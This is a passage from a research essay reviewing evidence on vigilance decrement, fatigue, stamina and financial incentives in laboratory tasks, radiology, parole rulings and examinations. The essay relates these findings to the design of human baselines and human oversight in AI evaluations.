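The criterion can also be expressed as β = e^(c·d′). In the example, nine answers in ten are sound. If all correct decisions are worth the same and all mistakes cost the same, the best β is 9, which for this reviewer means a c of about 1.1. With that criterion, the reviewer would find only 46% of the errors but get 93% of all decisions right. If hits and misses counted nine times as much, the best β would be 1 and the same reviewer would find 84% of the errors. Paying annotators by overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to overlook rare errors, even when they are rested.

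Some of the decline over a watch may come from people learning how rare signals are. Training sessions usually contain many signals, so people start out expecting too many and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation for the shift in criterion. Because the shift would come from learning rather than fatigue, a rest would not reverse it.

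### When sensitivity itself declines

Researchers disagreed from the 1960s onwards about whether d′ falls during a watch. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman found that it fell only when events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and people also had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. People need that remembered standard to detect a tone slightly louder than usual, but not to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, because the burst itself contains everything needed for the decision.

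A meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues (1995) found losses of sensitivity in many more situations. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and the average effect was a loss of 0.71. These are the averages by type of task, as Klein and Feltmate report them, with the number of conditions in brackets:

| Comparison | Material | Slow events | Fast events |
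|---|---|---|---|
| Within the display | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Within the display | Letters, digits or other symbols | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| With a remembered standard | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| With a remembered standard | Letters, digits or other symbols | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

(The conditions in the table add up to 136 and their weighted average is 0.64, so the overall figure must come from a slightly different calculation.)

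In a more detailed analysis that used the exact pace of events, the predicted loss rose with pace from near zero to about 1.0 for sensory comparisons with a remembered standard, and to about 0.5 for symbols compared within the display. It fell slightly for the other two combinations. The bottom row of the table is probably the closest to checking text against a grading guide, but it contains only eight conditions. See and colleagues divided each loss by the variation left over after removing stable differences between people, which is usually smaller than the ordinary spread of scores. A loss of 0.71 therefore does not mean that the average person fell 0.71 standard deviations in the ranking.

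Some of the losses may not be real, because people make almost no false alarms in many monitoring tasks, and this makes a change in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose someone's hit rate falls from 84% to 69% while their true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. Their d′ is 4.0 both times. But among 200 non-signals, researchers would most likely count no false alarms in either period. Since z(0) is minus infinity, they have to replace the zero with a small number, such as half a false alarm, and the measured d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3.

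David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek made this objection in 2016 and tested it. Their participants watched a stream of words and looked for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included a few lures, names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the analysis included only targets and lures, people became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that the 2016 paper ignored large parts of the literature, and consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in every kind of monitoring.

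Newer studies vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses, in which the person isn't attending, lower its ceiling, because someone who looks away a tenth of the time will miss a tenth of even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task.

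Researchers haven't settled whether people truly lose sensitivity during long tasks. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that d′, a measure of sensitivity, fell sharply between the first and last blocks of an 18-minute task with 900 trials. The fall was 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes, compared with 0.40 among people who received regular feedback. Recent work suggests that a true loss of sensitivity is less common than See and colleagues thought, but people detect fewer signals whether or not they lose sensitivity. The cause matters for a human baseline because someone who has become more cautious or stopped looking can still tell signals from non-signals when asked to.

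### Why performance declines

One prominent explanation is that monitoring drains a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. This account fits the findings that harder discriminations often produce steeper declines, that lack of sleep makes the decline worse and that breaks help. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to studies in which participants rated the mental workload of monitoring tasks as high on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

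It is less clear what the resource consists of. One proposal is glucose, with a reserve of glycogen in the brain's support cells for short bursts of effort, but Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show a causal role. In an experiment by Jesper Hopstaken and colleagues, performance declined over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered a reward. This is a bigger problem for the idea of a limited resource, because people who had run out of it should not have been able to recover unless they had been holding some back.

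Underload theories hold that when a task offers too little to do, people get bored and their attention drifts to other thoughts. People do report more of these thoughts as a session goes on, and making a task more varied or engaging has improved performance in several studies. The high workload ratings count against the simplest version of the theory, in which the task is too easy, but a task can be both dull and tiring.

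Experiments on task complexity have produced mixed results. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, though participants missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison gave people three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. A moderate load may be best, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that one experiment found this pattern and another failed to reproduce it.

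A third explanation treats the decline as a change in priorities. According to the opportunity-cost model, proposed by Robert Kurzban and colleagues, using attention on one task means giving up the chance to use it on another, but doesn't use it up. People keep weighing the two tasks, not necessarily consciously, and feel effort when something else would be more worthwhile. This explains why a reward can revive someone after two hours. The related resource-control account holds that the mind wanders by default and that people gradually lose the control needed to stop it. Evidence for that loss is mixed. One study found a fairly small correlation between declining control and declining detection, and another found no decline in control at all.

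These explanations are hard to separate because each can account for a fall in detections, and several may be true at once. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had people combine a detection task with simulated driving for about 12 minutes. The timing and shape of the decline depended on the measure and on the pace of the targets, and they used all three explanations to account for the results. In *Advances in vigilance research*, a review of new research, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) also conclude that no single theory is enough. In two of the studies they discuss, greater motivation or interest reduced both the growth of distraction over time and the fall in performance.

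### Keeping the reward at stake

If people try less hard over time because the task becomes less worth their effort, the way researchers pay a reward should matter as well as its size. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, using photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Nine in ten showed a city and the rest showed a mountain. Participants were told to press a button when they saw a city and not to press it when they saw a mountain.

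In an earlier study, the same laboratory compared unrewarded participants with three rewarded groups. One group could change the length of the task by performing well, and two earned money for good performance. Rewarded people were more accurate and steadier overall, but all four groups declined at statistically indistinguishable rates. This looked like good evidence for depletion, but Esterman and colleagues noticed that shrinking stakes might also explain the decline. When people earn money a little at a time, they have less left to win or lose as the task goes on. If $18 is at stake at the start of a ten-minute task, about $9 remains after five minutes and $1.80 after nine.

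They therefore designed a version in which the whole $18 stayed at stake. Participants lost all of it if they pressed for one particular mountain, outlined in green, which they believed could appear at any time. It always appeared after ten minutes, and the analysis used only the ten minutes before it. In the comparison version, each mistake on a mountain cost 25 cents. Each experiment had 18 participants, who did two tasks one after the other (Esterman and colleagues excluded one person in experiment 1b). The figures show the change in d′ per minute:

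| Experiment | First task | Change | Second task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 3 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

At −0.08 per minute, d′ falls by about 0.64 between the first two minutes and the last two. With small losses, d′ declined significantly whether the task came first or second, so practice alone didn't prevent the decline. The decline disappeared in all three experiments that put the large-loss task second.

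When it came first, performance declined steeply in experiment 1b but not significantly in experiment 3, although the task and conditions were the same. Averaging the two groups gives about −0.07 a minute, which is close to the decline with small losses. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task makes extra mental demands that motivation can't overcome. Chance differences between small groups are another possible reason, since the same condition produced significantly different slopes in the two experiments.

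Experiment 3 is further complicated because, by the second task, participants had already seen the green-outlined mountain arrive late and so may have saved their effort for the end. Their response times did become steadier over those ten minutes. Saving effort can't explain the results of experiments 1a and 2, because nobody in them had seen the large-loss task before.

The experiments make pure depletion an unlikely explanation for a decline within ten minutes. They don't show what would happen over two hours or a working day, and all participants were between 18 and 30. The comparison with the earlier study is probably the most useful part for evaluators. A bonus for each correct answer may raise the whole baseline and still leave people worse at the end than at the start.

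### Long tests and hard problems

People taking a difficult test are always working on varied questions, and they don't have to wait for a rare event. Phillip Ackerman and Ruth Kanfer (2009) studied how the length of such a test affects people. They had 239 first-year university students take tests like the SAT, an American university admission test, in sessions of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. Every student took all three, and the researchers balanced the order of the sessions and the versions of the test.

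The students felt more tired the longer they worked, but their average scores were higher in the two longer sessions than in the standard three-and-a-half-hour one. Differences in personality, interests and motivation predicted how tired students felt better than session length did.

Practice between sessions can't easily explain the higher scores, because Ackerman and Kanfer balanced the order of the sessions. Students may have warmed up during the longer sessions, or tried harder because they expected to get tired. The averages could still hide a decline near the end. If performance dropped by 10% in the last two hours of a five-and-a-half-hour session, the session average would fall by less than 4%, and a modest benefit from practice within the session could offset that. These students had done well enough in earlier tests to get into university, so they may have had more stamina than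 most people.

People can also feel more tired without doing worse on shorter tasks. In *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age-Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026) gave 18 young and 16 older adults about 43 minutes of a task in which they clicked for every digit except 3 and 6. Fatigue rose in both groups, but performance did not decline. A new digit came only every three to four seconds, and people could rest for as long as they liked between the eight blocks, which may have prevented a decline. With 34 participants, the study could also have missed a small decline.

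Lapses can also become more frequent while results stay stable. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* estimates that people doing a monitoring task that relied more on thinking than on perception lapsed more often as time went on, but processed information with less internal noise when they were attending. The changes partly cancelled out, and the effect on responses was modest.

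### Which evaluation tasks resemble a watch

Hemmerich and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. By that definition, a long task isn't a vigilance task merely because it is long or boring. The pace also matters, since people tend to do better when they control it. Applying these two tests to common kinds of evaluation work gives roughly this picture:

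| Work | Rare targets? | Who sets the pace? | Resemblance to a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an AI agent live for dangerous actions | Yes | The agent | Close |
| Labelling a stream of mostly harmless outputs | Yes | Usually the annotator | Fairly close |
| Reviewing medical images, most of them normal | Yes | Usually the reader | Fairly close |
| Grading answers when about half are wrong | No | The grader | Partial |
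| Solving mathematics problems | No | The solver, within a time limit | Slight |
| Programming for a day | No | The programmer | Slight |

This sorting is based on how the tasks are designed, and the laboratory results don't show how much a paid annotator's work declines. An annotator who can pause after every item is better protected against decline than Mackworth's participants were. But annotators paid per item have a reason not to pause, and many get no feedback.

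Grading can move from one category to another as models improve. When half of a model's answers are wrong, the grader finds a mistake every minute or two and has good reason to keep looking. If only one in a hundred is wrong, mistakes are about as rare as the skipped steps on Mackworth's clock. Graders may then miss a larger share of them, which would make the model look better than it is. A baseline for human graders measured on an older model's answers might not apply to a newer model's.

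The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results largely from making people keep watch on someone else's terms. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in realistic studies of automated driving and surveillance. Even if Hancock is right, the decline would matter for evaluations, because the evaluator usually chooses the task and its length.

A day of programming is closer to Ackerman and Kanfer's test than to Mackworth's clock, but it is longer than their longest session and far less structured. Programmers have to decide what to try next and when to give up, more than the students did. The students' results are therefore a reason to doubt that METR's contractors did much worse simply because they had worked for several hours, but they can't rule it out. Parts of the day can also resemble Mackworth's task, such as waiting for a rare fault to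 recur or reading through hundreds of lines of AI-written code that are nearly all correct.

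## Records from clinics, courts and examinations

Most volunteers in vigilance experiments lose nothing when they miss a signal, but a patient may die if a radiologist misses a tumour, and an applicant who does badly in an entrance exam may lose a university place. Hospitals, courts and examination boards keep records of millions of such decisions, which could show whether the decline in performance seen in the laboratory also occurs when mistakes have consequences. The main difficulty is that somebody usually decides the order of the cases. If hard or hopeless cases are scheduled together at the start or end of the day, the effect of that order can be mistaken for fatigue.

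### Two readers, two orders

In the English breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If readers tire during a batch and both take it in the same order, both will be tired when they reach the last women. Reversing the order for one reader should give those women one fresh reader, and so help find more cancers.

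Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reading order affects cancer detection, using mammograms from 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. For each batch, software randomly assigned the two readers to read the mammograms in the same order or in opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, excludes the 0.05-point increase (one extra cancer per 2,000 women) that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

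However, the trial is weaker evidence about individual readers than its size suggests. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and that the two readers' misses are independent. If they read the batch in the same order, both miss 4% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, an average of 6.5%. If they read it in opposite orders, both miss 6% throughout (20% of 30%). Even with this severe decline, reversing the order would change the outcome for only 0.5% of cancers, or roughly one woman in 20,000, which is far too few for the trial to detect.

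In a more informative analysis of the same data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared how individual readers performed at different positions in the batch. The odds that a reader found a cancer were about 1% lower at the 40th woman than at the first, with an interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. A large decline within a batch is therefore unlikely. But readers need only 20 to 30 minutes for 40 women, and the decline seen in the laboratory may still be under way at that point.

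### What readers do in a long session

Many readers went through several batches in a row, so the same group could also study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break, counting any 20 minutes without a recorded decision as a break. Assessing 200 women takes most readers more than two hours.

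Over a session, the readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th, while the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 women. The trial's reversed batches helped to rule out an effect of case order, because recall fell in the same way whichever end of the batch a reader started from. Recall also fell in sessions of every length, so the decline did not come from mixing slow readers who took many breaks with fast readers who took few.

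The share of women in whom readers found cancer did not change significantly. From this, the paper concludes that there was no vigilance decrement and that accuracy improved. But the estimate is also consistent with a modest loss. The odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (interval 0.994 to 1.0008), which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 women (interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise).

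A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found a decline similar to the one estimated in the English study. Radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 women than at the start, compared with about 4% fewer in the English study. The two studies are usually contrasted because only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' criterion for recalling a woman became stricter while their sensitivity, d′, stayed the same. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, readers who make that change must miss more cancers. Readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women at the start of a working day and 96.5% in the later part of a long session. If a reader initially found 80% of cancers, a change of that size in the criterion alone would lower the figure to about 76%. The researchers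 argue that English readers start out so cautious that almost none of the women they later stop recalling have cancer. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit a small drop in the share of cancers found.

Rest made readers more inclined to recall women. After at least eight hours without reading, they began at a recall rate of about 5%, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also counted shorter breaks. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports a similar pattern with three-dimensional mammograms. A team led by Craig Abbey found that readers raised fewer false alarms and read faster as a batch went on, with no change in the share of cancers they detected. The team attributes this to the eye adapting to the images. A baseline that uses only the first few cases after a rest may therefore show more false alarms than ordinary practice.

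### Errors late in a shift

In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) analysed 2,922,377 examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Reviewers found major errors in 4,294 of them, or 0.15%. On average, these errors occurred nine hours into a shift, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

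The second comparison looks like strong evidence that overwork causes mistakes, but it would arise even if it didn't. A radiologist who reads 160 scans has four times as many chances to make an error as one who reads 40. If every scan carried the same risk, shifts with an error would have an average volume of about

(mean² + SD²) / mean = (67.6² + 60.2²) / 67.6 ≈ 121

SD is the standard deviation of the number of examinations per shift. The observed figure of 119 is almost exactly the number expected if busy radiologists made no more errors per scan than others.

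The peak late in the shift has a similar weakness, because it is a peak in the number of errors and radiologists may have read more scans in those hours. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates per examination, which are easier to interpret. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans, radiologists made major errors in 0.13% of examinations by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%. Patients scanned at night may be more seriously ill, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

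*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several smaller studies that tested people on a fixed set of images. In one, 22 radiology residents (doctors in training) and 22 qualified radiologists looked for nodules on chest scans before and after a day's work. The residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the qualified radiologists' accuracy did not change detectably. In another, 12 radiologists and residents scored 0.926 on bone X-rays during the day and 0.806 after a night shift. In a study of real reports, 10 residents on long shifts made major errors in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier.

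These results make it hard to dismiss fatigue among medical experts. The clearest drops in performance are in trainees and people who have worked through the night, who are unlike a screening reader halfway through a morning. Even residents don't always do worse at night or late in the day. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that reviewers corrected 25.1% of 14 junior radiologists' daytime reports and 21.9% of their night-time ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

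### Parole hearings and the order of cases

The most famous claim about tired professionals comes from a 2011 analysis by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break for food, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges worn down by repeated decisions chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* (Tampubolon, Situmeang and colleagues, 2023) still lists what a judge eats among the outside influences that might affect a ruling.

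Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied within months that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each group the prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. That order alone would make the approval rate fall through a session and recover after a break, however alert the judges were. But it wouldn't produce a fall from 65% to nearly zero, and Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

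Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed in simulations that ordinary planning by judges could also exaggerate the effect considerably. Approvals took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly quick refusals at the end of the session. Daniël Lakens objected in 2017 to the size of the drop. He argued that if missing a snack changed decisions this much, no court or hospital could function in the hour before lunch, and people would have noticed long ago.

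Judges may still become harsher or more hurried as they tire. But these records can't show how much fatigue changes their decisions, because the time since the last break also determined which prisoners they saw. Controlling for a known difference between early and late cases, such as whether the prisoner had a lawyer, doesn't account for differences no one has identified.

### The same exam question, early and late

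Examinations can solve the ordering problem because examiners can shuffle the questions. Brazil's university entrance exam, the ENEM, has 180 multiple-choice questions over two days, with no scheduled breaks. Candidates receive one of four booklets at random, each with the same questions in a different order. Reyes used the records of about 15 million students to compare how often they answered a question correctly when it came early versus late.

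The share of correct answers fell by 21.4 percentage points over a day without any adjustment, but by only 7.2 points when comparing answers to the same question. Two thirds of the apparent decline therefore came from differences between the questions, the kind of error that critics of the parole study had in mind. The remaining third is still a large effect on an exam where students averaged 34.3% and guessing among five options would give 20%.

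The 7.2-point estimate is partly an extrapolation. The examiners shuffled questions only within a subject, so no question moved from the start of the day to the end, and Reyes scaled up the effect of smaller moves. Fatigue may not be the only cause, because candidates had an average of three minutes per question on the first day, and those who ran short of time would also have done worse on the last ones. Indifference is an unlikely cause, since the result largely decides which universities a student can attend.

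Time of day has a much smaller effect. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, studied Danish public schools, where the class timetable and computer availability determined when pupils took national tests. The study used about two million results from children aged 8 to 15, according to HealthDay's *Standardized test scores decline with each passing hour of school*. Each hour later in the day lowered scores by 0.9% of a standard deviation, and a 20- to 30-minute break raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation. A five-hour delay would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

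Timetables aren't a lottery, but they are less closely tied to a pupil's ability than a parole board's schedule is to a prisoner's chances. The precision of the estimate comes from the size of the sample and doesn't make the effect important for a single child. (Harvard later found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site about papers she co-wrote, Sievertsen states that she never had access to the Danish raw data and took no part in the analysis.)

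Scores don't always decline during long exams. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* compared scores on the first 50 and second 50 questions of three university exams that took students about two hours each. The scores were equal in two exams and rose from 74% to 79% in the third. This fits Ackerman and Kanfer's results, although easier questions in the second half could have hidden a decline.

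### Measuring and training stamina

People differ in stamina, so a long test partly measures it. Reyes estimated how quickly each Brazilian student's performance declined during an exam and found that this predicted later earnings. Among students of equal ability when fresh, those with one standard deviation more endurance earned 5.4% more early in their careers, compared with 15.4% for a similar difference in ability. Reyes also estimated that halving the exam's length would shrink the score gaps between richer and poorer students by more than a quarter.

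Brown and colleagues measured how pupils' performance declined during tests in Indian primary schools. They ruled out some other explanations for the decline by shuffling the questions, giving pupils ample time and, in the listening test, using a recording to set the same pace for everyone. The tests lasted only 12 to 30 minutes, but pupils were 12% less likely to answer a question correctly in the last fifth than in the first. The fall was 18 percentage points in mathematics, 6 in listening and 3 in abstract reasoning.

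They then assigned pupils at random to 10 to 20 hours of practice over about half a school year, mostly in 20-minute sessions. One group solved mathematics problems and another played demanding puzzles without words or numbers. Both reduced the decline in the second half of the tests by about 22% but did not affect performance at the beginning, which suggests that the pupils had gained stamina rather than knowledge. One measure still showed the benefit three to five months later, while a cruder one was too imprecise to confirm it.

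Prizes had almost the opposite effect. When pupils could win toys for high scores, their results in the first tenth of the test rose by 16 percentage points, but then declined at least as fast as without prizes. Motivation therefore mattered a great deal even when the children were fresh.

These were young children from mostly poor families, so their rate of decline doesn't show how fast professional programmers would decline. Brown and colleagues also found declines among full-time data-entry workers, but present that evidence as only suggestive. More generally, a baseline can depend on how much practice its participants have had at sustained thinking.

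### The effects side by side

The studies measure different things, but most can be roughly compared by how much less often people got something right. The changes below are relative, so a fall from 79% to 75% counts as 5%.

| People | Outcome | Comparison | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English screening readers | Cancers found | 200th woman against first | −8% (−21% to +3%) |
| Norwegian screening readers | Cancers found | After 100 women against the start | −5% |
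| Radiology residents | Accuracy on chest scans | After a day's work against before | −5% |
| Qualified radiologists | Accuracy on chest scans | After a day's work against before | No detectable change |
| Radiologists and residents | Accuracy on bone X-rays | After a night shift against daytime | −13% |
| Radiologists | MRI and blood-vessel CT reports without a major error | Overnight against daytime | −0.1% |
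| Brazilian applicants | Correct answers to the same question | End of day against start | about −20% |
| Indian pupils | Correct answers to the same question | Last fifth of a short test against first | −12% |
| Israeli judges | Requests approved | End of session against start | nearly −100% |

The Danish results are among the smallest effects, but they don't fit this scale because they are in standard deviations. Judges' approvals aren't right or wrong answers, so that row only shows how far the parole result lies from the others. The choice of scale also changes how large an effect looks. The sixth row is a 0.1% fall in good reports, but the same figures amount to a 53% increase in major errors, which a hospital would care about more.

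The largest of the more believable effects are in exam candidates, children and people who have missed a night's sleep. Qualified experts who had slept and were doing familiar work showed small losses or none. Expertise explains only part of this difference, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. An exam question can be hard for every candidate, while most mammograms are normal.

### What protects experts

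Practice is the most obvious explanation for experienced professionals' stamina. Every English screening reader has to examine the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, and qualified radiologists kept up their accuracy over a day in which residents lost some of theirs. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the same difference between the two groups in detecting fractures. Some of the advantage could also come from selection, because people who can't sustain their concentration may leave such jobs. Practice probably protects less against lost sleep, as five of the 12 people in the night-shift study were senior staff.

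Control over pace may matter just as much. Readers can look at a mammogram until they have finished with it, whereas the signals on Mackworth's clock disappeared in a second. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe research in which airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In the same research, performance declined over time only when the bags came quickly.

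Opinions differ about compulsory breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening readers work without interruption as long as they wish, partly because each break brings back some of the false alarms. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, which covers meetings where cancer specialists plan treatment, treats the lack of formally enforced rest breaks as a gap in protection. Both positions could be right for their own settings, because a screening reader can pause unnoticed between two women's images, while a doctor in a meeting has to keep up with the group's list of cases.

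Double checking catches some of what one person misses, though it doesn't keep anyone alert. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a series of 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. Finding those 82 required recalling 612 more women, and about 87% of these extra recalls were false alarms. The gain has little to do with fatigue, because two fresh readers also miss different cancers.

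English screening readers have all of these protections, along with regular audits, so the trial can't show which matters most. Participants in AI evaluations often have only some of them. A contractor on a long METR task can set the pace and take breaks, but works alone on unfamiliar code, with no second person to catch a mistake. The screening results are good evidence that a decline isn't inevitable in skilled work, but they don't show that such a contractor is as well protected as a radiologist.

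## Experiments that change pay and stakes

Screening radiologists and METR's contractors differ in training, experience, pay and the consequences of a mistake, so comparing them can't show how much any one of these matters. Researchers isolate the effect of stakes by giving people the same task and randomly varying what they can earn. The results are useful to evaluators because paying more is the obvious remedy when participants don't seem to be trying.

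### Effort and know-how

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people under different levels of performance-based pay, including none. The most common result was that pay made no difference to average performance. Camerer and Hogarth included studies they happened to know of. They also counted results without pooling them, so some null results may come from samples too small to show a modest effect.

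Their explanation treats effort as labour and know-how as capital. Pay can get more labour out of someone within an hour, but know-how takes days or years to build. Pay should therefore help when people know how to do a task but wouldn't otherwise do it carefully, as in clerical work. It should do little when they are already trying hard, when nearly everyone succeeds anyway, or when they have no idea how to solve the problem.

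Performance pay can improve results on one task and barely change them on a similar one. In a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe, people studied a list of 28 checks that accountants look for in an audit. One group received a flat $2, while the other earned 10 cents per correct item, with $5 more for the top five people. The second group worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 in the flat-fee group, but when they only had to recognise the items on a new list, they scored 16.3 against 15.8. Extra time helps with recall because people can keep searching their memory, but it hardly helps them recognise items on a list.

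Extra effort can lower accuracy. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict which students had won honours and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to trust their own judgement instead and got 63% right.

Introducing pay changed results more often than raising existing pay did. Pay also often narrowed the spread of results without moving the average, probably because fewer people gave thoughtless answers. This affects any baseline that uses more than the average. If the mean stays at 60% and pay cuts the standard deviation from 10 points to 6, the human score on a best-of-two baseline, like the simplest case in *TasteVal*, falls from 65.6% to 63.4%.

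Most research on pay measures how much people produce, while AI evaluations usually score whether the answer is right. Camerer and Hogarth describe a meta-analysis of 47 studies by Jenkins and colleagues (1998). Pay usually raised quantity in the 41 studies that measured it, generally in clerical work, but had weak effects on quality in the other six. A review by Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996) found frequent gains from pay in detection and clerical tasks but essentially none in problem-solving.

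### A month's income in Nairobi

Few of these experiments offered life-changing sums, so people might still reason better if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large incentives. Some students could earn up to 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) and others up to 13,000 ($130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 10,000 to 12,000 shillings.

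The students worked on problems that people reliably get wrong. In one, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to give the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, and earned the bonus only if they were within two percentage points. The correct answer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

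Most people answer far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. The other tasks tested whether an irrelevant number would sway students' estimates, whether they could work out which cards to turn over to check a logical rule, and whether they would resist a tempting wrong answer to a trick question. Easier versions of two of the tasks brought the total to six.

Students with the large bonus took about 40% longer to answer, so they did care about the money. In five of the six tasks, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students with the small bonus, and between 40% and 90% of their answers were still wrong, depending on the task. On the sixth task, the trick questions, they improved by about 0.20 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that people can often catch a tempting wrong answer by checking it, but checking doesn't teach them how to combine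 probabilities. Within each pay level, students who took longer did hardly any better, much as longer thinking didn't predict good moves in chess.

The 95% confidence intervals for these null results rule out improvements of more than 3 points on the most precisely measured task and more than 18 on the least. Enke and colleagues assigned the small and large bonuses at random, but the comparison with no pay is less secure because everyone did an unpaid task first and a different, paid one second.

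Sixty-eight researchers and students with training in experimental economics had predicted a 25% improvement from introducing ordinary pay and another 25% from the very large bonus. If specialists overestimate the effect of pay this much, evaluators should be careful about blaming a low human score on low pay. But Enke and colleagues chose tasks on which people make persistent reasoning errors. Higher pay might have a much larger effect on a programmer who knows how to fix a bug but finds the work tedious.

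### Surprise payments before a test

The clearest evidence that low effort can distort a comparison comes from schools. Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues (2019) gave secondary-school pupils in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question mathematics test. Just before it began, some American pupils received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills and were told they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Some pupils in Shanghai received the equivalent in yuan. The pupils learned about the money too late to study for it, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

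American pupils with money at stake attempted more questions, particularly towards the end of the test, and answered more of them correctly. The Shanghai pupils' scores did not change. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same increase in effort would have raised the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 international mathematics rankings. That estimate is based on a handful of schools, which may not represent either country.

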